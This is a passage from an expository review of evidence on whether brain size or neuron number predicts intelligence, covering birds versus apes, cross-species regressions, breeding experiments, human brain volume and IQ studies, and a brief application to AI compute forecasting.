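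This is good evidence of what a parrot can do, but weaker evidence against Macphail. Pepperberg thinks Alex's training probably helped him show an understanding of relative size rather than creating it. A pigeon might understand more than it can show in a test without words, and that would be a contextual difference.

Direct comparisons are harder for Macphail to explain. Balakhonov and Rose cite experiments in which monkeys had a clearly larger working memory than pigeons on the same task with the same analysis. Ring doves also lose track of hidden objects that crows and parrots can follow. A defender of Macphail could still look for an explanation in the equipment, the reward or the training, but a real difference in ability becomes more likely if the same species keeps doing worse after researchers have changed all three.

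### Where each group is ahead

Birds do better than primates on some measures. Balakhonov and Rose report that corvids have been more successful than monkeys at learning an identical task, judging whether two things are the same or different. Ravens develop quickly, and those that Pika and colleagues tested did as well at four months as at sixteen. Parrots can answer questions aloud, which lets researchers ask them about things that are difficult to test in other animals. The parrot Alex, for example, could say what he saw in an optical illusion.

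In a direct comparison, the clearest advantage for apes is in tracking food as it moves between hiding places. Apes may also have a small advantage in causal reasoning and in communicating with people, although the estimates are uncertain. Many abilities that once seemed special to primates no longer clearly distinguish them from birds. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) lists causal reasoning, waiting for better rewards and following hidden objects among the skills on which some birds are comparable to primates.

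Lists of what birds and apes can do depend on what researchers have tested. AI Impacts found very few tasks that researchers had given to both birds and primates in the same form. If only apes have shown an ability, birds may not have been properly tested for it, and vice versa.

### What a match can fairly mean

Some corvids score as well as apes on several tests, and some parrots show abilities that researchers once thought required a primate brain. The evidence does not yet show that crows and parrots are as intelligent as apes in general. Grouping crows and parrots together is also too broad, because most of the direct comparisons with apes involve ravens, and parrots have done badly on two of the same tests.

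The weaknesses in the evidence matter less for the argument that a small brain can be enough for a task, because one clear success establishes it. The crow that chose the right tool nine times out of ten had a big enough brain for that task, whether it was planning or using association.

The match is too narrow to be a serious problem for the hardware view. Ravens did clearly worse than apes on spatial tasks, and some of the closest matches come from tests too easy to reveal any advantage chimpanzees might have.

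A fair test of whether crows and parrots match apes more widely would give both groups similar training and tasks hard enough that neither gets everything right. It would measure how quickly they learn, since birds and apes could reach the same score after very different amounts of practice. It would also include many more animals. *ManyFishes* (2025) describes how fish researchers have begun to pool their work across laboratories, starting with a study of self-control.

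## How well brain size and neuron number predict performance in other animals

Researchers test many species because comparing only two, such as ravens and chimpanzees, can't show whether brain size or neuron number predicts ability in general. They then fit a regression, a line or curve that relates each species' score to some property of its brain. The best predictor has varied with the animals and the test. Absolute brain size has predicted performance best in primates and on tests of self-control, and relative brain size has predicted it best in carnivores. Among birds, species with more neurons in the pallium tend to innovate more.

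### Primates

Deaner, Isler and colleagues (2007) made the best-known comparison of primates, in *Overall Brain Size, and Not Encephalization Quotient, Best Predicts Cognitive Ability across Non-Human Primates*. Nobody had given the same set of tests to enough species, so they used an earlier analysis that had pooled many published experiments to estimate the general ability of each group of closely related species. Absolute brain size predicted these estimates best, while EQ and other measures corrected for body size did poorly. Measures based on the neocortex were no better than whole-brain size.

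*Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022) says that research on primates consistently shows this, although it ranks the ratio of neocortex to the rest of the brain alongside absolute size. Willemet cites two studies with contrary results. In one, macaques and baboons did about as well as apes with much larger brains.

None of this evidence can separate the effect of brain size from that of neuron number. In primates the two increase together, so brain size would predict ability well even if neuron number were the real cause.

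### Self-control in 36 species

MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tests, the cylinder task and the A-not-B task, to 567 animals from 36 species. In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly finds food in one place and then watches someone move it to another. It fails if it searches the old place. Absolute brain volume predicted the scores best.

Both tests are fairly undemanding. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* points out that the cylinder task only requires an animal to hold back a useless movement, while self-control in the stronger sense means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. *The comparative science of “self-control”* (2015) praises the size of the data set but argues that the conclusions drawn from it give no insight into how self-control evolved.

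The original sample also included very few birds. Ravens and jackdaws later matched apes on the cylinder task, and *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports good scores for great tits. Absolute brain size predicts scores poorly once such birds are included. Neuron number predicts them better, because birds pack many neurons into small brains. Across birds and primates, scores tend to rise with the number of cortical or pallial neurons, but the researcher who showed this did not rule out shared ancestry as the explanation.

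The A-not-B results may come mostly from monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) reanalysed them and found that no other group did significantly better than guessing. Brain size predicted scores on this task among monkeys and apes but not among other mammals. But the data included only three bird species and one rodent, so the failure to beat guessing tells us little about either group.

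### Carnivores and a puzzle box

Another team gave a harder problem to 140 carnivores from 39 species in North American zoos. Each animal had to open a steel-mesh box, scaled to its size, to get the food inside. Forty-nine animals from 23 species succeeded. They became faster with practice, which suggests that they were learning the solution and not just using force.

This time relative brain size predicted success, but absolute brain size did not. The effect was statistically significant, but its true size could plausibly be anything from 15 percent of the estimate to nearly double it. When the researchers counted only each animal's first three attempts, the effect fell just short of significance.

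The animals' behaviour at the box mattered at least as much. The researchers compared statistical models using an index of fit that penalises complexity. Leaving out brain and body size worsened the fit by 3.2 points, while leaving out dexterity, time spent on the box and the variety of actions an animal tried worsened it by 10.1. Some of these behaviours may reflect intelligence, so the comparison doesn't show that brain size was unimportant.

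The table gives results for the five families with at least ten animals. Relative brain size is on a logarithmic scale, where 0 is the size expected for the animal's body.

| Family | Relative brain size | Animals tested | Opened the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears | 0.20 | 13 | 69% |
| Raccoons and relatives | 0.08 | 13 | 54% |
| Weasels, otters and relatives | −0.01 | 17 | 47% |
| Cats | −0.09 | 52 | 29% |
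| Dogs, wolves and foxes | 0.19 | 25 | 24% |

In four of the five families, success rates follow the order of relative brain size. The exception is the dog family, whose brains are as large for their body size as those of bears but which had the lowest success rate.

Neuron number predicts performance no better here. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* stresses that carnivores with larger absolute brain volumes also tended to do better at the box, which would support the neuron-count view if larger brains had more neurons. But it also reports that a brown bear's cortex has only about as many neurons as a cat's, despite being ten times larger, and that a golden retriever's has more than either. If the number of cortical neurons determined success at the box, dogs should have done better than bears.

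Bears may have done well because they are strong, persistent and used to getting at hidden food. Persistence is hard to tell apart from intelligence in such tests. *In what sense are dogs special?* notes that researchers who tested meerkats on new problems doubted that cognitive ability had much to do with the animals' success.

### Innovation in wild birds

The strongest evidence that neuron number predicts performance comes from wild birds. Researchers used the isotropic fractionator to count neurons in 111 species and compared the counts with a database of more than 4,400 published reports of birds eating new foods or using new feeding techniques. They left out owls, which are hard to watch at night, so the main analysis covered 99 species. They also controlled for ancestry, how much scientists had studied each species, and factors such as whether it lived in cities.

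Birds with more neurons innovated more, even after accounting for body mass. The relation was clearest for the pallium, less clear for the cerebellum, and least clear for the brainstem, which is less involved in cognition than the pallium. It was also clearer for new techniques than for new foods, as expected on the neuron-count view if inventing a technique takes more intelligence.

Birds with more densely packed neurons innovated less. This doesn't fit well with Dicke and Roth's idea that close packing helps by shortening the distance signals travel. But larger bird brains have more neurons and lower density, so the benefit of having more neurons could mask a smaller benefit from density.

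The study is weaker evidence that neuron number predicts innovation better than brain size does. In these birds, absolute and relative brain size together accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in the number of pallial neurons, so it is hard to separate the effect of neuron number from that of brain size.

Counts of technical innovations seem to reflect problem-solving ability. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* (2024) tested captive songbirds and found that species known for new techniques in the wild solved more problems in the laboratory, but species known for eating new foods did not. Problem-solving was associated with both absolute and relative brain size.

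### Why the correlations are fragile

Related species resemble each other partly because they inherited the same traits. A regression that treats each one as a separate piece of evidence can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose a researcher tests six invented species, three burrowers descended from one ancestor and three climbers descended from another:

| Species | Brain (grams) | Test score |
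|---|---|---|
| Burrower A | 10 | 42 |
| Burrower B | 12 | 40 |
| Burrower C | 14 | 38 |
| Climber A | 50 | 82 |
| Climber B | 52 | 80 |
| Climber C | 54 | 78 |

Across all six species, the correlation between brain size and score is 0.99. If the species were independent data points, a correlation this strong would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Yet within each of the two groups, the species with the largest brain has the lowest score. The climbers may have inherited both large brains and high scores from their common ancestor, along with good eyesight and nimble hands. In effect, the six species provide only one comparison, between two groups.

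Biologists deal with this by building a family tree into the regression. They assume that close relatives will have similar scores, so the regression gives less weight to the resemblance among the three climbers and more to differences that evolved separately. The correction matters a great deal in the puzzle-box study, where the researchers estimated the influence of ancestry at 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

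Willemet argues that using a family tree can't help when the relationship between traits, such as brain and body size, differs between groups. He fitted a single line for brain and body size to insectivores (shrews, hedgehogs and similar animals), monkeys and apes. The monkeys and apes with the largest brains seemed to have smaller brains than expected, and the insectivores with the smallest brains seemed to have larger ones.

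Correcting for body size also magnifies the effect of measurement error. According to *Whatever you want* (2019), body size alone accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in brain size among primates, which leaves less than 10 percent as variation in relative brain size. If measurement error makes up 3 percent of the total variation, it matters little in a study of absolute brain size, but it would make up more than 30 percent of the variation in relative brain size.

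Relative brain size can also change because body size changes. *Why big brains?* (2021) cites evidence that changes in brain size lagged behind changes in body size as carnivores evolved, with no sign of a lag in primates. A carnivore with a large brain for its body may therefore belong to a lineage whose bodies recently shrank. This makes relative brain size harder to interpret in carnivores, the group in which it predicted success.

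Results also depend on choices that researchers could reasonably make differently. *Whatever you want* tested every combination of six common explanations for primate brain size and found that the apparent cause changed with the variables included. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022) compared published brain and body sizes for more than 1,000 bird species and found substantial disagreements between sources. Their analyses of crows and their relatives supported several contradictory conclusions about what drove the evolution of brain size, depending on the data and the model. In both papers, the outcome was brain size rather than test scores, but regressions on test scores use the same kinds of data and usually cover fewer species.

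The equipment can favour some bodies over others, as Bobrowicz and Osvath showed when cats' scores changed with the size of the tube. A broad comparison can also miss differences between close relatives. Group size made no difference across the 39 carnivores, but *Big Cat Coalitions* reports that lions, the most social of the big cats, did better than leopards and tigers on a similar puzzle box.

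### Whether to replace brain size or the whole approach

The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe made an influential case against such comparisons in 2007, but researchers kept publishing them. *Beyond Brain Size* (Logan, Avin and colleagues, 2018) renewed the criticism and listed nine assumptions behind the comparisons, including that brain size reflects neuron number, that the parts of a brain grow in proportion to the whole, and that behaviour reveals cognitive ability unambiguously. The paper argues that several of the nine are false and that the others lack support.

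One of Logan and colleagues' examples is FOXP2, a gene involved in human speech. When researchers gave mice the human version of its protein, the mice did better on some learning tasks. Certain cells deep in the brain developed differently, but the size and overall shape of the brain hardly changed. Comparing brain sizes would not reveal this difference. Logan and colleagues also point to machine learning, where a program may do better on more hardware but gain even more from a better algorithm on the same hardware.

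They recommend studying specific brain structures and behaviours in closely related species, and comparing individuals within a species, before drawing conclusions about distantly related species. They would also stop using humans as the standard for judging other animals.

Herculano-Houzel, in *Embodied (Embrained?) Cognitive Evolution, at Last!*, agreed with much of this but wanted to drop brain size as a predictor altogether. As an example of the confusion it has caused, she cites two research teams that used the same data on mammals to ask whether the cortex outgrows the cerebellum as brains get larger. The team that used volume as a guide to processing capacity concluded that it does, while the team that used surface area concluded that the two keep pace. Neuron counts later showed that the cortex and cerebellum gain neurons together, and that neither volume nor surface area is a reliable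 guide to how many they have.

She also rejects the idea that differences between individuals are a small-scale version of differences between species. Individuals vary much less than species do, so a real relation is harder to detect among individuals. Experience also shapes each brain, so two animals with the same number of neurons may differ greatly in what they can do.

Herculano-Houzel makes a strong case for counting neurons rather than weighing brains. But her reply doesn't address the other half of the criticism, that researchers don't know how to measure cognitive ability across species. Her point about individuals applies to correlations but not necessarily to slopes, so a large enough study within a species can still be informative.

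### Tyrannosaurus rex

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel applied neuron counts to extinct animals. She estimated the number of neurons in the forebrains of 29 species of dinosaurs and pterosaurs, the flying reptiles of the same era, and proposed that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had "macaque- or baboon-like cognition". Her argument had three steps:

1. The cavity in a fossil skull shows how large the brain was.
2. Scaling rules from living birds and reptiles convert brain size into a number of neurons.
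3. A living animal with a similar number shows what the dinosaur could do.

Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues dispute all three in *How smart was T. rex?* (2024). In birds and mammals the brain nearly fills its cavity, but in crocodiles it fills only part of it, and a smaller part as the animal ages. Tyrannosaur skulls suggest the same arrangement, so the cavity overstates the size of the brain.

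The second step depends on whether a dinosaur's neuron number scaled with brain size as in birds or as in reptiles, which have far fewer neurons in a brain of the same size. Herculano-Houzel used relative brain size to judge which extinct animals were warm-blooded. Caspar and colleagues point out that this method classified the same pterosaur species as warm-blooded under one name and cold-blooded under another. With revised brain sizes and a different statistical model, they estimated significantly fewer neurons for *T. rex* and other large predators.

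They object to the third step, arguing that neuron number is a flawed guide to intelligence even in living animals. The evidence from birds makes this objection more debatable than the other two, but the other two are enough to undermine the comparison with baboons. An error in the brain size estimate carries over into the neuron count and then into the conclusion about behaviour, which nobody can check by testing a dinosaur.

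### Pilot whales

Long-finned pilot whales are the most serious apparent exception to the neuron-count view. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) used stereology to estimate that the whale's neocortex has 37.2 billion neurons. They concluded that the number of neocortical neurons can't explain why people are more capable than whales.

This count may be several times too high, as the stereological count for the minke whale seems to have been. The comparison with people also depends on the counting method. The pilot whale count is 2.3 times the usual human figure, which comes from the fractionator, but only 1.8 times the highest of the three human averages given earlier.

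The pilot whale's count could still be right, because pilot whale and minke whale brains could follow different scaling rules, as rodent and primate brains do. The two lineages separated more than 30 million years ago, and minke whales are filter feeders, while pilot whales are large dolphins that hunt in groups. A fractionator count of a pilot whale's cortex would largely settle the question.

Even if the higher figure is right, it's unclear how much it would count against neuron number as a predictor. Researchers have hardly tested pilot whales on the tasks they give to apes and crows. People's advantage over whales also comes partly from language, hands and accumulated culture, so the gap between the two species doesn't reflect only what their brains can do.

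### Small-brained human relatives

Two extinct relatives of ours, by contrast, had small brains but left possible signs of advanced behaviour. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until at least 60,000 years ago and had a brain of about 426 millilitres. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago, with a brain of roughly 465 to 610 millilitres. If the primate scaling rule held for *H. floresiensis*, it had about 28 billion neurons, a third as many as a person and about as many as a chimpanzee.

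Excavators found stone tools in the same cave deposits as the bones of *H. floresiensis*. The bones are older than any known trace of modern humans on the island, so *H. floresiensis* very probably made the tools. The clearest evidence of fire in the cave dates from after modern humans arrived, although researchers early on credited *H. floresiensis* with using fire.

Making simple stone tools may not require much more than an ape's brain. In the 1990s a captive bonobo named Kanzi learned to strike sharp flakes from stones, though people had to show him how and his flakes were cruder than early human ones. The Flores tools therefore suggest that an ape-sized brain can support a lasting tradition of toolmaking, but this is a smaller advance than the one from chimpanzees to modern people.

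The claims about *H. naledi* are bolder and much less certain. In 2023 Lee Berger and his colleagues announced that it had buried its dead and engraved the walls of a cave. Critics replied that the team had not shown that anyone dug the graves, since bodies can end up in hollows naturally, and that nobody had dated the engravings. A revised version of the burial study in 2025 did not end the dispute. If the claims are correct, they will be good evidence that differences in brain organisation can matter more than a twofold or threefold difference in brain size, but they are still too uncertain to rely on much.

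### Guppies and dogs

Virtually all the evidence linking brain size to ability across species is correlational, as *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* acknowledges. Breeding experiments can test causation more directly. Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred pairs of guppies and then measured the parents' brains. They started one line from the offspring of parents with large brains for their body size and another from the offspring of parents with small ones. Logan and colleagues put the difference in relative brain size between the lines at about 15 percent.

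Large-brained female guppies were better at learning to tell two shapes from four, but large-brained males were not. In a later experiment, large-brained females survived longer than small-brained ones in streams with a predatory fish, and again the males showed no benefit. Logan and colleagues note that almost all the effects depended on the sex of the fish or the details of the test. A general increase in intelligence should have produced more consistent effects.

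Marhounová and colleagues (2019) then used the fractionator on females from the two lines. The large-brained fish had more neurons in the whole brain and in the telencephalon, and neuron density was about the same in both lines. The 19 mice mentioned earlier showed no relation between brain size and neuron number, perhaps because ordinary differences between individuals have many causes, while the guppies had been selected for brain size over generations. Selection may also have changed other traits, including the proportions of the brain, so the experiment can't show that the extra neurons caused the females' better learning.

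Dog breeding is a similar experiment on a larger scale, although breeders weren't selecting for brain size. Horschler and colleagues (2019) analysed tests that owners ran at home on more than 7,000 purebred dogs from 74 breeds, controlling for how closely the breeds were related. Dogs from larger-brained breeds were better at remembering where food was hidden and at waiting when told not to take it. On the other tests, the relation with brain size varied widely.

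The sample is far larger than any in the comparisons between species, and all the animals belong to one species, so differences in body plan and senses matter less. But Horschler and colleagues had no direct brain measurements for most of the dogs, so they estimated each breed's brain weight from its body weight. Their result therefore also shows that bigger dogs do better on these two kinds of task, and it can't show whether the cause is brain size or something else about being a big dog.

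## Brain volume and IQ in people

Studies of people, unlike the dog study, can use direct measurements of living brains from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They have compared brain volume with IQ in tens of thousands of people, and those with larger brains score slightly higher on average. Researchers disagree about how strong the relation is and why it exists.

### How the estimate fell

Before brain scanners, researchers compared the outside dimensions of people's heads with rough signs of ability such as educational achievement. Both measures were too noisy to give a reliable correlation. In 1991, Willerman and colleagues published the first MRI study of brain size and IQ in healthy people, which found a correlation of 0.51 among 20 men and 0.33 among 20 women. With only 20 people, a measured correlation of 0.51 means the true value could plausibly be anything from about 0.09 to 0.78.

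Later researchers pooled such studies in meta-analyses, which usually give larger samples more weight. McDaniel (2005) combined 37 samples totaling 1,530 healthy people and estimated the correlation at 0.33. Ten years later, Pietschnig and colleagues combined 120 samples totaling 6,778 people and got 0.24. They included patients as well as healthy people, and asked other researchers for unpublished results. The unpublished correlations averaged 0.17, compared with 0.30 for the published ones, which suggests that researchers had been more likely to report strong results.

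Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, expanded the analysis to 194 samples and 26,764 people. The correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.23 overall and 0.24 among healthy people. It was about the same in men and women, and in children and adults. More recent studies tended to report weaker correlations. This pattern is common in psychology, because a small early study is more likely to attract attention if chance has exaggerated its result.

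The true figure may be slightly lower still. Several of Pietschnig and colleagues' statistical checks for missing studies suggested a value of 0.20 or 0.21, although others found no sign of a problem. However, one of their own choices lowered their estimate. They counted 30 of their 454 results as zero because the original papers called the correlation "non-significant" without giving a number, and the papers' authors did not reply to a request for one.

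A single large study avoids most of these problems. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (2019), Cox, Ritchie and colleagues studied 18,426 people aged 44 to 81 from a British health database. Each had at least one test score and a brain scan made with the same equipment. The researchers published their plan in advance, so they had less freedom to choose a method that gave a striking result. They estimated the correlation between brain volume and the general factor at 0.276, with a margin of error of 0.024.

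### Whether better tests give a higher figure

Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain volume and intelligence*, argue that the true correlation is about 0.40. They reanalysed 32 samples of healthy adults from the 2015 meta-analysis and made two main criticisms of the lower estimate.

The first is that many studies recruit people with similar IQs, such as university students. This is called range restriction, and it weakens a correlation because there are fewer differences in IQ for brain volume to go with. A standard correction is:

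r_c = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the sample, r_c is the estimate for the whole population, and u is the standard deviation of IQ in the population divided by the standard deviation in the sample. If a study of students found a correlation of 0.30 and their IQs had a standard deviation of 12 instead of the usual 15, u would be 1.25 and the corrected correlation would be 0.37. In the 32 samples, the correction raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.30.

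The second criticism is that many studies measured intelligence badly. Gignac and Bates graded each study's testing by the number of tests, the range of abilities they covered and how long they took. An "excellent" assessment had at least nine tests of three or more kinds of ability and lasted at least 40 minutes. A single test of abstract puzzles was only "fair", even if it took just as long. The corrected correlations between brain volume and intelligence were 0.21 for fair testing, 0.32 for good and 0.39 for excellent. Gignac and Bates rounded the last figure up to 0.40 because even the best tests contain some random error.

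UK Biobank data provide independent evidence that test quality matters. An earlier analysis used one test, with 13 questions to answer in two minutes, and found a correlation of 0.177. Cox and colleagues used four tests and a statistical model to extract what the scores had in common, and found a correlation of 0.276. The change in measurement alone could explain much of the increase, although the two samples were not identical.

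In reply, Pietschnig and colleagues examined how much the estimated correlation depends on choices that reasonable researchers could make differently. They combined 27 ways of choosing studies, based on the participants' age and health and the quality of the tests, with 16 ways of doing the calculation, which gave 432 possible meta-analyses. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and most were a little over 0.20. When they applied nearly the same choices as Gignac and Bates to the larger set of studies, they got 0.34.

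This is a good reason to think that 0.40 is too high, but most of the 432 analyses include studies with mediocre tests, so their agreement on a lower figure doesn't make it correct. If good tests measure intelligence more accurately, the few analyses limited to good tests could be closer to the truth than all the rest. The updated data partly support this. Among healthy people, the uncorrected correlation was 0.31 with excellent tests and 0.19 with good ones. It was 0.33 with fair tests, which doesn't fit the pattern, but only seven samples fell into that group.

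The two sides disagree partly because they are answering different questions. The best estimate of the correlation a typical study will find between brain volume and IQ is about 0.24, but the correlation is probably closer to 0.3 when intelligence is measured well. Even a correlation of 0.40 would mean that brain volume accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in IQ.

### Whether larger brains cause higher scores

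A correlation between brain volume and IQ could arise without either affecting the other. Children from richer families might be better fed, which could increase brain growth, and also better schooled, which could raise their scores. Tall people might also have larger brains and tend to marry clever people. Their children would then inherit genes for both height and intelligence, even if the genes for one had no effect on the other.

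Comparing siblings helps rule out both explanations. Siblings grow up in the same family, and each inherits a random half of each parent's genes. If a parent carries one gene for a larger brain and an unrelated gene for a higher IQ, a child who inherits the first is no more likely to inherit the second, unless the two lie close together on the same chromosome. A sibling with a larger brain should therefore score higher only if brain size and IQ are more directly connected.

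Early studies comparing siblings had fewer than 100 participants and found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to have the higher IQ. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) reports a within-family correlation of 0.18 between brain volume and IQ, after allowing for measurement error, among 1,022 people from an American brain-scanning project. It also reports a correlation of 0.19 between head circumference and IQ in a second sample of 2,698 people. Family background and marriage patterns therefore cannot explain the whole relation, though they may explain some of it. Siblings can still differ in other ways that affect both brain size and IQ, such as an illness in infancy.

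Genetic evidence addresses some of the remaining doubts. Brain volume is highly heritable. *What Twin Studies Tell Us About the Heritability of Brain Development* reports that genetic differences accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in total brain volume in a sample of 258 Dutch twins and their siblings. Researchers use genome-wide association studies to find the genes involved. These studies test millions of places in people's DNA for variants associated with higher or lower values of a trait.

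Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, compared a genetic study of brain volume in 47,316 people with one of intelligence in 269,867. They estimated a genetic correlation of 0.24, so genetic variants associated with larger brains have a weak tendency to be associated with higher intelligence too. They identified 92 genes linked to both traits, most of which help regulate cell growth.

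Shared genes alone would not prove that brain size affects intelligence, because one gene can have two separate effects. Lee and Morris (2025), in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, explain how researchers can learn more by testing the relation in both directions:

- If larger brains raise intelligence, any variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence, at least slightly.
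- A variant that raises intelligence need not enlarge the brain, because it could work in another way, such as by changing how synapses adapt.

Jansen and colleagues' results fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume had effects on intelligence in the same direction. If each had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would have been about one in 17 million. Of the 243 variants most clearly linked to intelligence, only 151, or 62 percent, had effects on brain volume in the same direction. If higher intelligence caused brains to grow, the variants linked to intelligence should have shown the near-perfect agreement instead.

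*Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* reaches a similar conclusion about infants. Mendelian randomization uses inherited genetic variants as a natural experiment, since chance decides which ones a child receives. Variants for a larger head in infancy were associated with better scores on intelligence tests, while those for birth weight and length were not. This suggests that brain growth matters for intelligence, rather than body growth in general.

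Lee and Morris conclude that the relation is "probably causal", but report that the 24-out-of-24 pattern weakens when larger genetic studies add more variants for brain size. They suggest that volume may be a proxy for the true cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain critical regions. If so, enlarging a brain would raise intelligence only if it also increased the true cause.

### Larger brains without higher scores

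Men and women are the clearest example of a difference in brain volume with no matching difference in IQ. Cox and colleagues cite evidence that men's brains are larger by 1.41 standard deviations on average, with little or no difference in average intelligence. If brain volume affected IQ between the sexes as much as a correlation of 0.24 implies within each sex, men would score about five points higher (1.41 × 0.24 × 15). Some test makers have dropped questions that favoured one sex, which would bring the averages closer, but this is unlikely to hide a general advantage across many kinds of test.

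Men have larger bodies as well as larger brains, so their extra brain volume may serve different functions from the extra volume one person has over another of the same sex. Other features of women's brains might also compensate for their smaller size. Either way, the same extra volume can accompany a higher IQ when comparing people of the same sex but not when comparing men with women.

Researchers disagree about whether the correlation differs by sex. Cox and colleagues found no difference. But *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* reports a correlation that was significant among women in every group examined but not among men in two of the groups. The slopes for men and women also differed significantly in UK Biobank data. The larger samples and the meta-analysis favour the view that brain volume matters about equally for both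 sexes.

Disease can also enlarge a brain without improving it. Many people with megalencephaly, an abnormally large brain, also have epilepsy or an intellectual disability. One cause is a mutation in PTEN, a gene that normally restrains cell growth. Many of the genes that Jansen and colleagues linked to both brain volume and intelligence also regulate cell growth, so a moderate increase in growth may help while a large one does harm. These cases don't contradict the correlation among healthy people, but they show that more brain tissue alone doesn't make someone more intelligent.

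Research on brain size has a history of misuse. In the 1830s and 1840s Samuel Morton, a physician in Philadelphia, ranked races by the volume of their skulls, and defenders of slavery cited his work. Francis Galton, who studied head size in Cambridge students, also founded eugenics, the movement to control who has children. In *The Mismeasure of Man*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked both this tradition and the claim that brain size is related to intelligence. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, note that critics have faulted him on the second point. But a real correlation between individuals doesn't show why two groups have different averages, because the causes of differences within a group may not be the causes of differences between groups. Better nutrition or schooling could raise one group's average even if genes explained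 every difference within each group. Applying the correlation to the difference in average brain volume between men and women would predict a five-point IQ gap that does not exist. The UK Biobank analysis included only people of white European ancestry, so it did not compare ancestry groups.

### A weak correlation can hide a steep slope

The slope matters more than the correlation for predicting the effect of a larger brain. Brain volume explains only about 6 percent of the variation in IQ partly because adults differ little in brain volume. In Cox and colleagues' sample, the average was 1,168 millilitres and the standard deviation was 111 millilitres, or 9.5 percent of the average. That includes the difference between men and women, and the standard deviation within one sex is probably about 8 percent.

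The slope follows from the correlation and the two standard deviations:

slope = r × (standard deviation of IQ / standard deviation of brain volume)

The standard deviation is 15 points for IQ and 111 millilitres for brain volume, so a correlation of 0.24 implies a slope of 0.24 × 15/111 points per millilitre, or about 3.2 IQ points per 100 millilitres. If the relation is wholly causal, a brain one standard deviation larger than average would add 3.6 points, a fairly large effect for an increase in volume of less than 10 percent. Using the standard deviation of brain volume within one sex would make the slope about a fifth steeper.

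Suppose instead that brain volume had a standard deviation of 30 percent, while each extra 100 millilitres still added 3.2 IQ points and everything else that affects IQ stayed the same. The correlation between brain volume and IQ would rise from 0.24 to about 0.62, and volume would account for about 38 percent of the variation in IQ instead of 6 percent, even though the brain would work exactly as before.

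The table extrapolates this slope to much larger brains for four estimates of the correlation, using the standard deviation of 9.5 percent and assuming that each correlation is wholly causal. One column shows the result if every extra millilitre adds the same number of IQ points, and the other shows the result if every 1 percent increase does.

| Source of the correlation | Correlation | IQ points per standard deviation | Doubled brain, equal points per millilitre | Doubled brain, equal points per percentage increase |
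|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, within families | 0.18 | 2.7 | 28 | 21 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, healthy people | 0.24 | 3.6 | 38 | 27 |
| Cox and colleagues | 0.28 | 4.1 | 44 | 32 |
| Gignac and Bates | 0.40 | 6.0 | 63 | 46 |

The predictions for a doubled brain range from 21 to 63 IQ points, and none is reliable. About 95 percent of people have brains within 19 percent of the average volume. The two assumptions give almost the same results over that range, so the data can't show which is right, or whether the benefit would stop altogether. A doubled brain would also need longer connections, more energy and a larger skull, and it might have the problems seen in megalencephaly.

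A chimpanzee's brain is about 69 percent smaller than a person's. With a correlation of 0.24, the two assumptions predict an IQ of about 74 or 53 for a person with a brain that size. Many people with an IQ of 74 hold a conversation, read and have a job, which no chimpanzee does. An IQ can't properly describe a chimpanzee, but the slope of IQ against brain size among people seems too shallow to explain the difference between the two species. Either the effect of size is much larger over a wide range of sizes, or something besides size separates us from chimpanzees, possibly wiring, a longer childhood or language.

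Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used evidence of this kind in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His model estimates how quickly AI might go from being able to do 20 percent of the mental tasks in the economy, weighted by their value, to being able to do all of them. The estimate depends heavily on how much more training compute the more capable system would need. Davidson's best guess was about 10,000 times as much, after allowing for better algorithms, but he was very uncertain. Among other evidence, he considered how ability changes with brain size, both among people and between people and chimpanzees. If a slightly larger brain makes someone noticeably more capable, the compute gap between the two AI systems might be smaller.

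If we apply the slope among people directly to machines, it suggests only a small gap in training compute between an IQ of 85 and an IQ of 115. At 3.6 IQ points per standard deviation of brain volume, raising someone's IQ from 85 to 115 would take a brain about 79 percent larger. If a network's parameters and training data both grew by 79 percent, its training compute would grow 3.2-fold.

This calculation assumes that the relation is wholly causal, that it continues far beyond the range of normal brains, that parameters affect a network as brain tissue affects a person, and that an increase in IQ corresponds to a known increase in the share of tasks a machine can do. The human data can't support these assumptions. The human evidence is therefore a reason to take a small gap seriously, but it is too weak to give a number for a forecast. It also gives some support to the hardware view, since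 size probably does affect ability among people, whose brains share one basic design.

### Cells and connections

Brain volume does not account for most of the variation in IQ, so researchers have looked for other brain features that predict it better. Combining several measures from brain scans improves the prediction. Cox and colleagues used the volume of grey matter and the volume and condition of white matter, which consists mostly of the fibres that connect neurons. Together these accounted for 13.6 percent of the variation in the general factor among older participants, but only 5.4 percent among middle-aged ones. In an earlier study of 672 older people, similar measures accounted for up to 21 percent, compared with about 12 percent for brain volume alone. Some of the association in older people probably reflects how well their brains have aged, so it may tell us less about why some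 young adults are more intelligent than others.

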